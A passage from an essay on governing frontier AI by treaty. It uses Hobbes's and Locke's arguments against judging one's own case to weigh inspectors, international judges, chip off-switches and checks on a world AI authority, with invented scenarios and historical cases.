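The Council gave Mosul to Iraq in December 1925. Turkey rejected the decision at first but accepted the frontier the following June, in a treaty that gave it a tenth of Iraq's oil royalties for 25 years. The royalties made the ruling easier for Turkey to accept.

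The UN Charter has a weaker version of the Mosul rule. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes under Chapter VI, where it mostly makes recommendations on settling disputes peacefully. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, so a permanent member can block a binding decision in its own case. The League's judges had stopped parties from doing this. States have seldom enforced the duty to abstain even where it applies, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

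The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for their inspections, has a better rule. An inspection that a member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The United States and China have both accepted this rule. It has barely been tested in practice, because no state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

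Copying the rule into the draft AI treaty would not work while the council had only two members. Barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide the case alone, and barring both would leave nobody to decide it. A council that could judge the United States and China would need members from other countries. With nine members, it would still have seven votes if neither of them could vote. Both governments would probably resist adding members more than any limit on chips, since neither now accepts outside rulings on its own AI.

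### A secret training run, judged in three ways

An invented dispute shows what difference each kind of body might make. States A and B have agreed to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A's satellites notice heat coming from an undeclared data centre in B. A's analysts think it contains 5,000 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second, and that it ran for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% of full speed. They calculate the total as

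5000 × 10^15 × 2,600,000 × 0.4 = 5.2 × 10^24

or about five times the limit. B replies that the centre was only answering users' questions with an old model, which involves no training.

#### No body

As with deterrence by sabotage, many of A's alarms would be false. If one in ten such data centres is breaking the agreement, and A raises the alarm over 80% of those that are and 10% of those that are not, about 47 of every 100 alarms are real. A cannot publish its best evidence without showing B how it spies, and B cannot easily prove its innocence without opening a building that may also contain military secrets.

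The two governments could still negotiate a visit. If they failed, A would decide alone whether a 47% chance was enough to justify an embargo or sabotage, and B would decide alone how to respond.

#### Inspectors only

Now suppose the agreement provides for inspectors from countries that both sides trust. They detect 90% of real violations and wrongly report a violation at 2% of innocent sites. Of every 100 accusations, they would correctly clear about 52 and confirm about 42. They would miss about 5 real violations and blame about 1 innocent state.

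In this example, inspectors would resolve more than half the accusations without a ruling. The benefit would be large because these are the disputes in which a government might otherwise punish a rival that had done nothing wrong. Inspections would also let honest states prove their honesty and deter some dishonest ones, which would have to expect outsiders to find out. Confirmed findings would make bargaining easier too.

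But in this case the inspectors unexpectedly find that B trained six models at the site, so its first story was false. Each took about 0.87 × 10^24 operations, and B's engineers then combined the six into a single stronger model. B points out that every run was below the limit. A answers that the combined model took 5.2 × 10^24 operations and is what the limit was supposed to prevent.

Further inspection would not settle this, because the two sides now agree about what happened. They disagree about whether the limit applies to each run or to the total, which is a question of right. Better drafting would have prevented this dispute, but engineers will keep finding methods the drafters did not think of. Inspectors also cannot say what B should do about the model, or whether A's embargo would be excessive.

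Inspectors are even less useful against a state that no longer cares whether it is caught. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency sought a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea later left the nuclear treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, despite the prospect of sanctions. The inspectors had given a valuable warning, but others had to decide how to respond.

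#### A body with binding rulings

Suppose instead that A and B have accepted a panel of seven judges, none from either country. After receiving the inspectors' report, the panel first orders B not to use the combined model until the panel has decided the case. It needs this power because a model can do its damage long before an ordinary court would finish. For the same reason, the draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

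The judges might then decide that the limit applies to the total and order B to delete the combined model, perhaps without further penalty because the wording was unclear. Or they might read the ban on "any training run" literally and decide that B has done nothing wrong. A would then have to live with a model that it considers dangerous, and could only ask for a change to the rule. Having a judge means accepting such rulings, which a government might refuse to do if it was sure the model could kill millions.

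The ruling would still change what each side could claim. If B lost and ignored the order, A might help enforce it, but A would no longer be enforcing only its own opinion. If B won, an attack by A would be a plain breach, and other governments would have less reason to doubt whom to support. Everyone else would also know from the ruling how to count operations in future.

The judges could not be sure of being obeyed. Inspectors could watch B erase the model from the data centre without knowing whether B had hidden a copy, so the judges might also have to order years of monitoring. If B were a great power, it might refuse to comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.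 Nicaragua had a law and a judge but lacked the third thing on Locke's list, the power to enforce the judgment.

Scher and colleagues mention a mechanism that might supply some of that power without a war. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. If each government controlled the switches in the other's data centres, the two would again be judging and punishing each other, and could do so faster. A panel could instead control both sets of switches and use them only to enforce a ruling. Both governments would then have to trust the panel with the power to shut down much of their AI industry, and they would want to know who could stop it if it made a mistake.

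## Who would judge the authority

Governments asked to trust such a panel could use Hobbes and Locke's argument against it. If nobody may judge his own case, the panel may not decide whether it has exceeded its own powers. Suppose it orders China to delete a model, and China answers that the treaty covers training runs but not finished models. The panel is now a party to the dispute. A higher court could decide between them, but China might then say that the court had exceeded its powers. Only a still higher court could hear that complaint, so the rule seems to require an endless series of judges.

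International lawyers regularly face the question of who judges the judge, and they usually end the series of judges early. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the court itself settles any dispute about whether it has jurisdiction. Hobbes and Locke both thought the series had to stop somewhere, but they disagreed about where.

### Where the series stops

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a king who takes the throne on condition that he governs in a certain way. If his subjects disagree about whether he has broken the condition, nobody has the authority to decide, so "it returns therefore to the sword again", and people are back in the state of war they had made a king to escape. For this reason, Hobbes's sovereign makes no promises to his subjects. They have agreed to treat his judgments as their own, so they cannot accuse him of injustice or punish him, although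 Hobbes admits he may still do wrong.

Hobbes argues in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, with power to punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs a third sovereign to punish him, "and so continually without end". Hobbes accepts that the last judge judges his own case because he thinks the alternative is to have no last judge.

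This proves that some disputes will never have an impartial judge, but not that one body must have the last word on everything, since different bodies could have it on different matters. Hobbes rejects that arrangement because "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and he compares a government shared between a king and two assemblies to a man with another man growing out of each side. He had some evidence, because England had just fought a civil war over such a division. But the United States has divided power between a president, a Congress and courts since 1789, and has had only one civil war in that time.

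Locke treats political power as a trust. People give it to a legislature for a purpose, and may take it back if the legislature works against that purpose. In section 240 of the *Second Treatise*, he says the people judge whether the legislature has broken this trust, because whoever appoints a deputy must be able to decide whether the deputy is doing the job. But the people have a stake in the answer, and Locke does not treat them as a court. When rulers and people disagree and neither gives way, there is "no Judge on Earth", and the injured side may "appeal to Heaven", which means fighting and leaving the verdict to God. Each man has to judge for himself whether that appeal is justified.

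Hobbes would say that if people may judge their own government, disputes will again be settled by force. Locke replies that this will seldom happen, because people put up with many mistakes and bad laws before they revolt, and rulers who know that a revolt is possible have reason to avoid provoking one. In Locke's state of nature, people judge their own side of every quarrel over a debt or a fence. Under a government they still keep that right of judgment, but they use it only when the government itself has become the danger.

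An AI authority could reduce self-judgment in the same way. When two states disagree about how to count a training run, judges from other countries may have no stake in the answer. These judges decide their own case only when the dispute is about their own powers. The regress therefore means that someone must sometimes judge his own case, but some arrangements are still better than others.

### Who "the people" would be

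Locke lets the people judge their deputy because they appointed him. This suggests that states should judge a world authority, since states would sign the treaty. If each state had one vote, the 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members would form a majority with less than 5% of the world's population. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have about 35% of them.

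States are also deputies of their citizens. Locke says that nobody can hand over his preservation to another's absolute will, so a government could not sign away its citizens' right to resist an authority that endangered them. On this view the final judgment belongs to the citizens, but there is no world electorate, and citizens of a one-party state have no peaceful way to express their judgment.

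A voting rule could count both states and people. The Council of the European Union passes most laws when at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's people, vote for them. States might use a similar rule to remove the judges of an AI authority, although India and China could block almost any removal by voting together. Governments would also still be voting on behalf of their citizens.

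### Vermeule's objection

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012) calls the rule that nobody should judge his own case (*nemo iudex in sua causa*) a misleading half-truth, and he thinks lawyers take it far too seriously. American law has many exceptions. Members of Congress set their own salaries, many state legislators draw the districts in which they stand for election, and federal judges hear lawsuits about federal judges' pay. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then rule on the charges, which is close to what Coke had condemned in *Dr. Bonham's Case*.

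Some of these exceptions are unavoidable for the reason Hobbes gave. Vermeule quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who points out that unless appeals go on forever, whoever has the last word rules on whether his own view is acceptable. Letting Congress and the courts each interpret the constitution for themselves puts "several foxes in charge of several henhouses", so it does not solve the problem.

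In other cases an impartial judge is available but too expensive. Players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees cost too much. Impartial people may also know too little, and relying on them may threaten an institution's independence, as the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 feared. James Madison thought it indecent for legislators to set their own pay, but he also thought that if the states paid them, the states would control them. An impartial judge may also be too slow. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be his accomplices, because a quick offer of pardon can end a rebellion while a legislature is still assembling.

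The leading AI states can defend judging their own models on the same grounds, above all expertise and speed. Vermeule is right that a critic must show both that a government is judging its own case and that somebody else could judge it better without unacceptable drawbacks.

Vermeule's examples, however, come from inside a working constitution, where other checks, which he calls "substitute protections", make self-judgment safer. Voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves, and Congress can impeach a president who pardons his accomplices. A Kenyan harmed by an American model can't use either check. By his test, then, states have a weaker justification for judging their own AI than legislators have for setting their own pay.

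In *A Fox in the Hedges*, Turley (2015) reviews the book in which Vermeule developed the argument, admiring the book but rejecting its larger theory. The theory is that constitution-makers should balance political risks against one another instead of guarding against the worst of them, because precautions against very unlikely disasters can cause the danger they are meant to prevent. This advice is hard to follow for AI because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe or a tyrannical world authority is.

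A better reply is that other people have to believe the verdict. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* considers a president who shuts down an investigation of himself because he is sure he is innocent. He may be deluding himself. Even if he is right, hardly anyone who doubted him before will believe him now. Expertise and speed make a self-judge more accurate or more useful, but they do not solve this problem of trust, which Hobbes raised and which matters most when the people who doubt the verdict have missiles.

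### How impartial international judges are

Nationality remains a factor when a case moves to an international court. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges, whom the UN General Assembly and Security Council elect. A judge may hear a case that involves his own country, and a state that is party to a case but has no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint a judge for that case.

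Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested statistically whether a judge's vote depends on the links between his country and the parties. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. Judges voted for their own countries about 90% of the time. Corruption is not the only possible explanation. A government that appoints a judge for one case will choose somebody whose legal views suit it, and a judge may honestly find arguments from his own legal tradition more persuasive. But the opposing state would have little reason to care which explanation was true.

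In *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, Ma and Guo found strong evidence that judges still favoured their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016.

Judges' votes also tend to reflect their countries' alliances. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) compares how judges voted up to January 2023 with how their home states voted in the UN General Assembly. In both bodies, the main division was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Judges whose countries were further apart in the Assembly disagreed more often, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour anti-Western ones. The study uses only votes on which the judges split, so the court as a whole is less divided than these results suggest.

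In a dispute over AI, the United States and China would be on opposite sides of that division. In March 2022, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. The vote was thirteen to two, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. The Indian judge voted with the majority, although India had abstained when the UN voted on the invasion, so judges do not always follow their governments.

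Suspicion of bias can also keep a state away from court. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejected the 2016 ruling against it. One of its complaints was that a Japanese judge had appointed most of the arbitrators while Japan had its own territorial dispute with China.

A mixed panel can still be much less biased than a party. Suppose a case is evenly balanced and seven judges vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting for the side his country is friendlier to. If four judges come from countries friendly to state A and three from countries friendly to state B, A wins about 53% of the time. If all seven come from countries friendly to A, it wins about 71% of the time. A single judge from A, voting as judges at the International Court have voted when their own country was a party, would find for A about 90% of the time.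 The choice of judges therefore matters a great deal, but even a panel drawn entirely from A's friends is fairer to B than A's own judge would be.

### Experts, paymasters and the missing rival

An AI authority would have further sources of bias that a general court largely avoids. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Few people can test a frontier model properly, and many of them work for the companies that build such models, own shares in those companies or hope to return to them. Vermeule notes that people with close ties to a very complex field usually have knowledge that a regulator can't do without.

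Hiring from rival companies would help with some disputes. Engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek would probably check each other's bias if the question was whether DeepSeek had broken a limit. But if they had to decide how high to set the limit for everybody, both might prefer a generous one, and their biases would reinforce each other.

Money is another way to control a judge. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI authority used the same scale, it could lose about a fifth of its income by ruling against either country.

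Madison wanted to fix legislators' pay in the constitution, perhaps by tying it to the price of wheat, so that nobody could use it to control them. A small levy on every advanced chip would be a modern equivalent, but because the authority's income would rise with chip sales, it would have a stake in the industry's growth, much as the College of Physicians had a stake in its fines. An endowment of $12.5 billion would avoid this. At a 4% return, it would provide $500 million a year without anyone's further consent, though governments might dislike it for that reason.

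The most serious danger is that the authority might become a despot with no rival to restrain it. In chapter 29, Hobbes complains that when a king breaks a promise to limit his power, foreign states help his subjects resist. The Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons against King John. Hobbes counts this as a weakness in a commonwealth, but it also protects the subjects. Under a world authority, there would be no foreign states to help its victims resist or to give them refuge.

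A panel that could only publish rulings would not pose this threat, but one that controlled off switches for other people's chips would. Hobbes says that command of the militia makes whoever holds it sovereign, "without other institution". If armies came to depend on AI, anyone who could turn off every state's AI would have something close to that command, so states could create a sovereign while believing they had only appointed a judge.

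### Ways to restrain it

One remedy is to have separate bodies make the rules, inspect for violations and decide cases. Inspectors who have accused a state of cheating want to be proved right, so they should not also decide the case. American law only partly follows this idea. At the lower levels of an agency, different staff must investigate and judge, but the people at the top may do both. Herz and Stack (2022) describe a stricter doctrine, under which no executive body may hold more than one kind of power. They warn that its consequences would be vast, because courts would have to police the internal structure of every agency.

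For AI, separating inspectors from judges seems well worth the trouble, but separating inspectors from rule-makers is less clearly useful, because inspectors examining new models will often be the first to see that a limit is out of date. Separation would also produce disputes about which body had authority over what, which somebody would have to settle.

States could also let the authority rule only on large training runs, forbid it to build its own models, and have its mandate expire after ten years unless they renewed it. Locke allows for a temporary power of this kind, which returns to the people when its term ends.

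Hobbes thought limits of this sort were dangerous because a ruler who accepts less power than peace requires will have to take the rest later, which will look unjust and give people a reason to rebel. He gives the example of the Athenians, who made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for Salamis, so that Solon had to pretend to be mad to propose it. An AI authority might face the same difficulty if dangerous models came to require less computing power than its rules covered. States can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance how to enlarge the authority's powers, for instance by a vote of three-quarters of the members.

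Outside review brings back the regress, but a few numbers show why this matters less than it seems to. Suppose that the panel decides 10% of cases wrongly. A reviewing court corrects 70% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.5%.

A second review of the same quality would reduce it to about 6.9% and a third to about 6.7%, and no number of further reviews would bring it below that. Most of the improvement comes from the first appeal, which is a practical reason, though not a logical one, to stop the series early. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the panel's. If the same governments chose the panel and the reviewers, even the first review might achieve little.

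Review also takes time, which matters when an order cannot be undone. Locke says a man may kill a highwayman who threatens his life, since the law cannot bring the victim back from the dead, but may not hurt a man who refuses to return £100, since a court can recover the money. By similar reasoning, the authority could immediately order a state to stop using a model, but should wait for the appeal before ordering the state to destroy the only copy.

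The last remedy is a right to withdraw, which gives states a peaceful version of Locke's appeal to heaven. It is also the nearest thing a world authority would have to a rival, because a body without the United States or China would lose much of its purpose. But a state that leaves whenever it expects to lose is judging its own case again. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

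A treaty can limit the damage by keeping a departing state answerable for what it did as a member. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and in 2025 the former president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested and sent to The Hague. An AI treaty could also require a year's notice and continue inspections until the state leaves, which would give other states time to prepare. The threat to leave would still protect powerful states far better than weak ones, because few people would change a ruling to keep a state such as Kenya in the treaty.

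### When a flawed judge is better than none

Hobbes gives two arguments for having a judge, and they set different standards for how good the judge must be. Under the partiality argument, the judge must be less biased than the parties, as most panels of outsiders would be. The standard is lower under the equal-standing argument. If two fair-minded states disagree and need an answer, a judge who errs as often as they do can still give them one, provided that both accept it. Bias does the most harm here by leading one side to reject the judge's answer. A panel that China regarded as Western would be of little use in a dispute with the United States, even if it was usually right.

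The harm the judge could do also has to be smaller than the harm it prevents. Locke thought a government that had turned on its people was worse than anarchy, because the dangers were just as great and "the remedy farther off and more difficult". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% with no judge. A panel that could only inspect and rule might lower it to 0.8%, with almost no risk of tyranny. A stronger authority that controlled the chips might lower it to 0.4%, but add a yearly chance of permanent tyranny. If the two disasters were equally bad, the stronger authority would be better than the panel only if that added chance was below 0.4%, and above 0.6% it would be worse than having no judge.

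Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny that precisely, so the weaker panel is safer, as long as the leading states obey it often enough to lower the risk at all. If the panel worked, the states could give it more power later, whereas they might never get power back from an authority that could switch off their AI.
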